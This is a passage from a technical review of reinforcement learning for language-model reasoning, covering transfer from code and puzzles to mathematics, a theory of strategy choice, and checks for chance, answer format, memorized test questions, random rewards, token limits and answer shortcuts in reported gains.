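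Their main ablation compares three sources of reward. In relative terms, the score on BIG-Bench Hard rose by 14% with checkers written in code, but by only 4%, from 65.9% to 68.8%, with answers that Claude had reasoned out in words. A third version, in which code computed a reference answer, reached 74.9%, almost the same as the checkers. Running code evidently mattered, but whether the code checked a solution or computed one made little difference. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, all three versions scored between 14.2% and 14.6%. The team reports no mathematics scores for this comparison.

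BIG-Bench Hard also favors this method, because many of the keywords came from showing a language model one problem from each of the benchmark's tasks. When the prompt included three worked examples, the untrained model scored 70.4% and the trained one 73.2%, so the gain shrank from 9.3 points to 2.8.

More task types helped, though not steadily. With about 16,000 puzzles in every case, the model scored 71.2% after training on 25 types, 69.9% on 100 and 75.2% on 400. Yang and colleagues, whose automatic scheduling of six subjects was described earlier, also found that training on a random mix of subjects beat training on any single one on every subject's tests.

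Puzzle training does not need variety to improve mathematics, however. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B Base on 5,000 problems from one field at a time. Mathematics training raised the MATH-500 score by 25.7 points. Training on a single type of logic puzzle, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, raised it by 24.2 points, while a collection of 36 puzzle types raised it by only 18.2. Mathematics training helped little with the knights-and-knaves puzzles, raising the score from 21% to 30%, compared with 98% after training on the puzzles themselves.

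The team suspects that the model had learned a lot of mathematics before reinforcement learning, so almost any practice in reasoning helps it use that knowledge. This agrees with the earlier result that training on ordinary chat requests raised MATH-500 scores nearly as much as training on mathematics. The explanation also suggests that puzzle training adds little once a model trains on mathematics directly. In the same study, mathematics training alone gave 82.8% on the mathematics test. Adding a stage of puzzle training lowered this to 79.7% if the puzzles came first and 78.8% if they came last.

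### A theory of strategy choice

If training mostly brings out existing ability, the question becomes which abilities it brings out. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, offer a mathematical account. In their theory, a model facing problem x first picks a strategy z and then uses it to produce an answer y:

$$\pi(z, y \mid x) = \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z)$$

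Reinforcement learning makes strategies that solve the training problems more likely. The change spreads to a new problem according to how similar the model's internal representation of that problem is to those of the training problems. Each strategy gets a score, which is the sum of the new problem's similarities to all the training problems that the strategy can solve. Let S be the set of strategies with the highest score, M the set that can solve the new problem, and π₀ the probabilities before training. In the limit of long training, the chance of picking a valid strategy becomes

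$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(M) = \frac{\pi_0(S \cap M)}{\pi_0(S)}$$

Suppose the new problem has a similarity of 0.6 to one training problem and 0.4 to another. Strategies A and B solve both training problems, so each scores 1.0, while C solves only the first and scores 0.6. S then contains A and B. If the model initially picks A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, training removes C and raises the probabilities of A and B to 0.625 and 0.375.

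| Strategies that solve the new problem | Chance of success before | Chance of success after |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| B only | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| C only | 0.20 | 0 |
| B and C | 0.50 | 0.375 |

The same training can therefore help a model solve one new problem and make it much less likely to solve another, even if both are equally similar to the training set. In the last row, the chance of success falls even though one valid strategy has become more likely.

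The formula depends on strong assumptions. All problems must draw on one fixed list of strategies, and training must not change the model's internal representations. The representations of different training problems must not overlap, and the model must be able to learn the right answer to every training problem. Training must run to its limit, with an extremely small but nonzero penalty for drifting from the starting model. The table also assumes that a valid strategy always gives a correct answer. Without that assumption, the theory treats the model's skill in carrying out each strategy on the new problem as unchanged by training. If B gives a correct answer 60% of the time, success in the second row rises from 0.18 to 0.225.

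Actual training stops well before the limit, so the shifts should be smaller. If training only halved C's weight relative to A and B, C's probability would fall from 0.20 to 0.11.

### Experiments on the theory

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B Base on 48,000 mathematics problems and compared how it answered 240 questions before and after training. A language model grouped the answers by strategy, with no labels showing which came from the trained model. Across 16 attempts at a question, the model used an average of 3.24 different strategies before training and 2.66 after.

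One programming question asks for the smallest difference between two numbers that are at least a given number of positions apart in a list. Before training, 8 of the 16 answers used binary search on a sorted list, 6 compared pairs one by one, and 2 sorted the positions by value. After training, all 16 used binary search. This is close to the case the theory describes, where S contains a single strategy.

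About 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the untrained model's 16 attempts. Training may therefore have added strategies, rather than only changing how often the model used existing ones. But the untrained model could already have had these strategies, since a strategy used in 5% of attempts has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

The team also trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same mathematics problems. Both models improved on MATH-500 and the AIME, but their scores moved in opposite directions on 8 of 14 tests outside mathematics. The table shows the six of those tests where both scores changed by more than two points.

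| Test | Qwen: before | Qwen: after | Gemma: before | Gemma: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0% | 23.6% | 24.4% | 21.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4% | 47.3% | 38.1% | 35.9% |
| Science (scientific knowledge) | 42.2% | 46.4% | 36.7% | 32.5% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3% | 66.1% | 69.3% | 65.0% |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0% | 63.5% | 76.5% | 68.1% |
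| ToolUse | 30.9% | 22.7% | 43.3% | 52.6% |

These runs show carry-over from mathematics to other subjects, so they are evidence about carry-over in general and only indirectly about code. The theory allows for opposite results because the two models favor different strategies before training. But the Qwen model was a base model, while the Gemma model had already been trained to follow instructions, and that difference could matter more than strategy. In one ToolUse example, the trained Qwen model made the correct tool call but lost the mark because it then invented further exchanges, which is a failure to stop rather than a poor choice of reasoning strategy.

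The theory also explains how a model can become more accurate on a single attempt and still solve fewer problems over many attempts. On AIME 2024, mathematics training raised Qwen's pass@1 from 15.7% to 33.5%, while pass@1024 fell from 90.0% to 83.3%. The fall comes from two questions. In 1,024 attempts at each, the untrained model had solved one three times and the other once. Training may have removed the strategies needed to solve them, but successes this rare could also disappear by chance.

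### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) uses invented puzzles to separate a model's choice of strategy from its skill in using it. Pang and Wang gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a short program that transforms strings of digits, along with an output, and asked for two inputs that produce that output. This is the earlier abduction task, but with more than one answer required. A solver can work backwards through the program (derivation) or try whole strings one after another (enumeration).

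After training, the model solved about 90% of puzzles with unfamiliar programs of the same kind and used derivation in 85% of its answers. On three harder sets, with longer outputs or programs that change the length of the string, it used derivation in less than half of its answers, although these puzzles needed it most. Accuracy dropped to 6% on the hardest set, and most failures were endless enumeration. In terms of the theory, the harder puzzles may have been too different from the training puzzles for the model's new preference for derivation to carry over.

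Pang and Wang then replaced half the training puzzles with ones that have a single valid input. These are less like the harder test sets, but they reward derivation more consistently. The model used derivation nearly twice as often on the harder sets, and its accuracy rose sharply. When three quarters of the puzzles had a single valid input, the model used derivation even more often but scored lower than with the half-and-half mixture. It chose the right approach and then made mistakes such as faulty modular arithmetic. The theory of strategy choice would not predict this loss, because it assumes that how well the model carries out a strategy on new problems is fixed.

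The average on six mathematics tests was 35.1% before training, 35.9% after training on the original puzzles and 39.8% after training on the half-and-half mixture. The rise to 39.8% is suggestive, but most of it comes from nine more correct answers on three small contests totaling 100 questions. On the larger MATH-500, the model trained on the mixture scored 75.8%, slightly below the untrained model's 76.0%.

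### Applying the theory to models trained on code

No one has measured strategies this way in the models that Sancaktar and colleagues trained, so applying the theory to them is an interpretation. Extra program-writing problems improved mathematics scores for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-32B but not for Qwen3-8B. Different initial preferences could have caused this difference, as they may have for Qwen and Gemma.

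The theory suggests a more specific reason why Qwen3-8B improved with four task types. Program-writing problems reward strategies that end in a general procedure, while the added tasks also reward calculating step by step and working backwards, which mathematics problems often need. Practice could also have made the model better at calculation itself, which the theory leaves out, and the similar form of the answers, mentioned earlier, may have helped too. All three explanations predict the same rise in scores, so the rise alone doesn't show which of them is right.

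The formula also fits these runs poorly because it assumes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and they had none. Cheng and colleagues note that without this penalty, training in their theory keeps only the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. In the example with A, B and C, B could then disappear along with C, and code training would narrow a model's options more than the formula suggests.

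Evidence on mixing code with mathematics is just as uneven. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on the 48,000 mathematics problems with and without 5,000 real code problems. After the same number of steps, the model trained with code scored 46.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 33.1% without it, and 31.4% on AIME 2025, compared with 25.2%. *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026) also reports largely positive transfer among mathematics, science and code. But Li, Pan and colleagues saw no benefit from adding code to the mathematics training of Qwen2.5-7B.

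The theory can explain both results by assuming that the two models have different preferences, but it could have explained the opposite results in the same way. To make a real prediction, researchers would have to estimate S and M before training. They could sample a model's strategies on MATH-500, record how often it uses each one and which ones succeed on each question, and identify which ones the code problems favour. If the theory is right, the model should do better on a question after training if valid strategies have a larger share of the initial probability among the favoured strategies than among all strategies, and worse if their share is smaller.

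## How to tell whether a reported gain in mathematics is real

Explaining why skills carry over is useful only if the gains are real. A model's mathematics score can rise by chance, because the model presents its answers differently, or because it has memorized test problems. Even a real improvement may have little to do with the synthetic problems. Each possibility needs a separate check.

### Chance

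Sancaktar and colleagues make 64 attempts at each of the 30 AIME questions. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each one. The typical error in its average score from the randomness of its answers is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{30 \times 64}} \approx 0.007$$

or 0.7 percentage points.

The choice of questions can cause a much larger error. Suppose instead that the model always solves 10% of all questions of this kind and never solves the rest. Repeated attempts then add no information, and an exam with 30 randomly chosen questions has a typical error of √(0.09/30), or 5.5 points. This is the largest typical error possible for a model that averages 10%. Real models fall between this case and one where the model has the same chance of solving every question. On MATH-500, with 10 attempts per question and an average score of 60%, the typical error is between 0.7 and 2.2 points.

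Some of the error from the choice of questions cancels when two models take the same exam, but not the error that arises when a training method helps mainly with geometry and the exam happens to contain a lot of it.

Scores also vary between training runs. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* repeated its training with four seeds. After reinforcement learning, the standard deviation between runs was 1 to 2 points on MATH-500, 2 to 3 on AIME 2024 and 4 to 5 on a set of 100 college mathematics questions. The model answered each question only once, so averaging over many attempts would probably have reduced these figures, especially on AIME, which has few questions.

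Even a standard deviation of 2 points between runs makes small differences hard to detect. With three runs per setting, the difference between two settings has a standard error of 1.6 points. Three runs also give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so a standard test at the 95% level would require a difference of about 4.5 points, or 8.6 with two runs per setting. A curve that stays ahead for thousands of steps is weaker evidence than it looks, because all its points come from the same few runs.

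### Answer format

A program usually finds the final answer in the model's text and compares it with the correct one. If it looks only in one place, such as inside the LaTeX command \boxed{}, a model can gain points by learning to write its answer there.

The counterexample study is an extreme case. Qwen3-4B was trained to disprove false theorems, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, and the training data included no problems from the tests below.

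| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 13% | 55% | 65% |
| GSM8K | 83% | 82% | 88% |

The paper attributes the initial 13% largely to the model's failure to follow the answer template. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, support this explanation with a separate test of Qwen3-4B, which scored 58.4% on MATH-500 under different conditions. Imitation therefore seems to have restored a score that the model could already reach, and the full procedure added perhaps 7 points rather than 52. The 5-point gain on GSM8K is better evidence that the skill carries over, because the untrained model already formatted its answers correctly on that test. The paper nevertheless lists the 52-point rise among its strongest evidence.

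The wording around the question can have a similar effect. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with its official chat template and 72.2% without it. If developers measure the starting score with the template, training can appear to add about 20 points just by getting the model used to the template.

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how much of a gain comes from format by scoring the same stored answers twice, first with answer extractors copied from public code and then with a single extractor that accepts a clearly stated answer in the box or in the text.

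Qwen2.5-7B answered one science question with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." After reinforcement learning on mathematics, it gave the same answer but put the B in a box. An extractor that read only boxes marked the first answer wrong and the second right. Over 500 such questions, the measured gain was 30.6 points with that extractor, 9.8 with Lyu's, and only 1.0 with a third that also picks up letters from the text.

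Format accounted for 82% of the reported gain on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each a model before and after reinforcement learning. The share was 77% when language models, rather than Lyu's extractor, read the answers. It was about 2% for one 32-billion-parameter pair.

These figures do not apply directly to mathematics tests. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, the models boxed 96% to 97% of their readable answers both before and after training, so scoring only boxed answers showed almost no format gain. But those models had trained on mathematics. A model trained on code gets no practice in presenting mathematical answers, and its format could get better or worse. Even Lyu's own extractor failed in a pilot with a Llama 3.1 8B pair, showing a loss of 19 points because the trained model put answers in places the extractor did not cover.

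Developers can run this check by rescoring saved answers, without retraining the model. They can also report how often the extractor finds an answer in the untrained model's output, which shows whether the starting score is credible.

### Remembered questions and random rewards

A model may have seen the test questions in its original training text. Wu and colleagues tested for this by giving models the first part of a problem and asking them to continue. One MATH-500 problem begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed it word for word with "2²⁴ a perfect nth power?" and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B wrote a different question, about divisors.

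The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a problem exactly after seeing the first 60%.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 20.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B Base | 32.0% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8% | 0% | 0% |

The drop to zero on AIME 2025 is strong evidence that the Qwen models' training data included many of the older questions, probably some with solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 4 of the 30 AIME 2024 questions correctly when given the full text, and also 4 when given only the first 40% of each question.

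If a model remembers test problems, almost any training can look useful. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers*, its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and also found a clear rise for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but little effect or a loss for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

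Random rewards should push each token's probability up as often as down, so it is surprising that they have any effect. One proposed explanation is the limit GRPO places on each update, normally about 20% in either direction. Once a token's probability falls below the lower limit, only updates that raise it count, and once it rises above the upper limit, only updates that lower it count. The limits are 0.4 and 0.6 for a token with a probability of 0.5, but 0.68 and 1.02 for one with a probability of 0.85. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the upper limit never applies to the second token. The net push on such tokens is upward, so random rewards can strengthen what the model already strongly favours.

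Wu and colleagues argue that in Qwen's case this includes remembered answers. To test this, they generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, each with 5 or 10 steps. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily with correct rewards, but random rewards gave no reliable gain. Their conclusion that this rules out Qwen's mathematical strength as the cause of the earlier gains goes too far, because long calculations differ from contest problems in more than novelty. Random rewards might bring out habits that help with contest problems but not with long calculations. Wu and colleagues also gave partial credit for answers close to the correct one, while the reward used for MATH-500 was all-or-nothing.

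Later replies have not settled the matter. *Checking the Checkers* describes a study that found that the limits had too small an effect to matter and that random rewards also produced gains in other model families. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that training with limits and random rewards mainly changes the entropy of the model's output. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports on a version of OLMo 2 trained with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The proposed explanation is that random updates can reinforce useful behaviour if the prompt already brings it out.

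All these explanations lead to the same precautions. Developers can test on questions published after the model's release, include in the experiment a model family that does not seem to have memorized the test, and run the same training with random rewards as a control.

### Training on something unrelated

A gain can pass all these checks and still have little to do with the content of the new problems. The earlier result on chat training, from *Where and What to Reward?*, was one example, and the paper's full set of runs is stronger evidence. Its eight reinforcement learning runs on Qwen3-4B Base used mathematics, questions from many other subjects, chat requests or mixtures of these, with two kinds of reward. All eight raised the MATH-500 score, from 71.6% to between 77.6% and 81.0%. The best and worst runs differ by 17 questions, too few to rank the prompts with confidence.

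The same happened in the other direction. Training on the mathematics prompts raised the HumanEval score from 58.5% to 82.9%, even though the prompts contained almost no programming. Chat training raised it to 82.3%.

Format explains little of the gains, since the error analysis described earlier traced them mainly to better reasoning. Memorization is also unlikely to explain all of them. Three of the runs, including the chat run, beat the untrained model at pass@k for every k up to 32 on the combined AIME papers from 2024 to 2026, and the 2026 paper is newer than the model.

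But training the model to imitate 5,000 worked mathematics solutions lowered its MATH-500 score to 65.8%, and training it to imitate 5,000 chat conversations lowered the score to 46.2%. The benefit came from reinforcement learning, and 1,000 prompts were enough to produce most of it.

A claim about synthetic code therefore needs a stronger baseline than the untrained model, such as the same model after equally long reinforcement learning on something else. The mathematics run gained 8.2 points on MATH-500 over the untrained model, but only 0.6 over the chat run. Its lead over the chat run was somewhat larger on the AIME, so training on mathematics may still have helped with the hardest questions.

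### The response limit

Training with a short response limit rewards a model for finishing in time. If the test has the same limit, the model can gain points by being brief. Lu and colleagues trained all their versions of GPT-OSS 120B with a limit of 16,000 tokens. To measure this effect, they tested the models at several limits. The table shows averages over eight mathematics tests.

| Training problems | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 | 24,000 | 32,000 |
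|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7% | 61.3% | 72.5% | 75.9% |
| Real, filtered | 54.0% | 67.1% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Direct prompting, filtered | 54.2% | 66.4% | 72.5% | 75.6% |
| MagicBeanStalk, filtered | 58.3% | 69.6% | 73.5% | 77.4% |

Doubling the limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens raised the untrained model's score by 14.6 points, a larger gain than any of the training produced at 16,000. At the longer limit, the model trained on filtered real problems scored 3.9 points below the untrained one, and the model trained on directly prompted variants scored 0.3 points below it. MagicBeanStalk's lead over the untrained model shrank from 8.3 points to 1.5.

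Even that 1.5-point lead is uncertain. The scores average three attempts per question, and four of the eight tests are contests with only about 30 questions each. If the models solve 80% of the contest questions, random variation in their answers to these alone could cause a typical error of up to 1.5 points in the difference between two averages.

Training on MagicBeanStalk problems seems to have improved the model's ability on very hard questions, although much of the gain on easier tests came from reaching an answer sooner. Lu and colleagues also tested the models on 47 very hard competition problems, with 16 attempts at each. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the untrained model solved 16.2%, the model trained on real problems 18.9%, the one trained on direct variants 20.6% and the MagicBeanStalk model 27.1%. The MagicBeanStalk model's lead over the untrained model barely changed when the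 limit doubled, going from 11.0 points at 16,000 tokens to 10.9 at 32,000.

Testing a model at a single token limit can't show whether it has become better at mathematics or only reaches its answers in fewer tokens. Using fewer tokens is still a benefit to anyone who pays for them.

### Shortcuts and lucky answers

Most mathematics tests check only the final answer, which can be right even when the reasoning is wrong. Training reinforces any strategy that earns the reward, including a shortcut. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) studied this with two puzzles that each have only one best solution, which let them check the solution as well as the answer.

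Alam and Rastogi trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on puzzles that ask for the longest increasing subsequence of a list, which is the longest series of rising values that can be picked without changing their order. For the list 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, it is 335, 452, 606, so its length is 3. When they rewarded only the correct length, the model stopped writing out its reasoning within a few updates. They then took the most common result from 256 attempts at each test puzzle. The length was right for about 58% of the puzzles, but the subsequence was right for only about 8%. When they rewarded the exact subsequence instead, the model got the subsequence right for 42%.

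They also found that simple features of the list, such as its length and the number of rises, predicted the trained model's answers well, but not the untrained model's. This is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it seems, because some of these features come from standard methods for solving the puzzle, so a model that solved every puzzle properly would also be predictable. The contrast between 58% and 8% is stronger evidence of a shortcut.

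In the other puzzle, the model had to choose as many non-overlapping activities as possible from a timetable. Rewarding only the number of activities also improved the schedules. The model's most common schedule was exactly right for 34% of the puzzles, up from 0.4%. A reward for the final answer alone can therefore improve reasoning, but a better score doesn't show whether it has.

A model's written reasoning is not reliable proof either. The usual method for this puzzle sorts the activities by finishing time first. After Alam and Rastogi rewarded exact schedules, the model often began with a list that looked sorted, but the order was fully correct only about 2% of the time. It still found the best schedule at least once in 256 attempts for about 60% of the puzzles.

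Pass@k is especially vulnerable to lucky answers. On the timetable puzzle, where the answer is at most 16, even the untrained model named the right number at least once in 256 attempts for nearly every puzzle, but it found the right schedule for only 14% of them. Lucky answers are much less likely on the AIME, which has 1,000 possible answers. In 64 attempts, random guessing would hit the right one about 6% of the time, compared with 98% if there were 16 possible answers. Models do not guess evenly, though, so a rise in pass@k at large k is most convincing when someone has also checked the reasoning behind the new successes.

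### The mathematics claim of Sancaktar and colleagues

This section checks the claim that synthetic code problems improve mathematics more than real code problems alone. Adding synthetic program-writing problems to the real ones raised mathematics scores for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-32B but not for Qwen3-8B. Training on four task types gave higher mathematics scores than training on real problems for both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B.

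| Other explanation | Evidence against it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Many attempts per question; three runs per setting for the smaller models | Only two runs per setting for Qwen2.5-32B; results shown as curves |
| Answer format | Real and added problems both ask for programs in the augmentation runs | No second extractor; three of the four task types end in a value |
| Remembered questions | Llama 3.1 8B recalls few of them | Both mathematics tests are older than the Qwen models |
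| Reinforcement learning in general | The baseline also trained on code, for as many steps | The sets may differ in how many mixed groups they produce |
| Response limit | The models do not reason at length before answering | No comparison at different limits |
| Shortcuts | AIME answers are hard to guess | No check of the reasoning |

The study is strongest in its comparison with other training. Sancaktar and colleagues compare their model with one trained for the same number of steps on real code, so both should have the general benefit of reinforcement learning. This is a stricter test than a comparison with an untrained model. But the synthetic problems may have produced more groups of attempts with both successes and failures, a doubt that also applies to the code results. In that case, unrelated problems of suitable difficulty might have raised the mathematics score just as much.

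The Llama result is the most important because memory is least likely to explain it. Qwen3-8B Base could complete the text of about a third of the MATH-500 problems and 7 of the 30 from AIME 2024, the two tests in the study. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B could complete only 3.8% of the MATH-500 problems and none from AIME 2024. However, Sancaktar and colleagues trained the Instruct version. Wu and colleagues did not report completions for that version, but they found that it answered 15% of the MATH-500 problems correctly after seeing only 60% of the text. Some of those answers may be guesses or inferences from the visible text, but a few could be remembered. The evidence from random rewards is more direct, because Wu and colleagues used the Instruct version and found that those rewards improved it little or not at all.

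Llama also improved with both synthetic sets, but the two gains are not fully independent evidence if, as seems likely, both were measured against the same three runs on real problems. If those runs were unusually poor, both synthetic sets would look good.

The Qwen2.5-32B result is weaker evidence because the comparison has only two runs on each side and the model may have memorized test questions. The smaller Qwen2.5 models have memorized many of them. Wu and colleagues did not test the 32-billion-parameter version, but among the Qwen3 base models, recall of MATH-500 rose with size, from 21.8% at 4 billion parameters to 43.6% at 14 billion. The larger Qwen2.5 model has therefore probably memorized at least as much as the smaller ones.

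For Qwen3-8B, memorized answers alone can't explain why four task types worked better than program writing, since both runs started from the same model. Memorization could contribute if training on tasks that end in a value makes the model better at recalling answers, and the format explanation discussed earlier also remains possible. The gain may reflect better mathematics, but it is harder to interpret than Llama's gain from added program-writing problems, where the form of the answers did not change.
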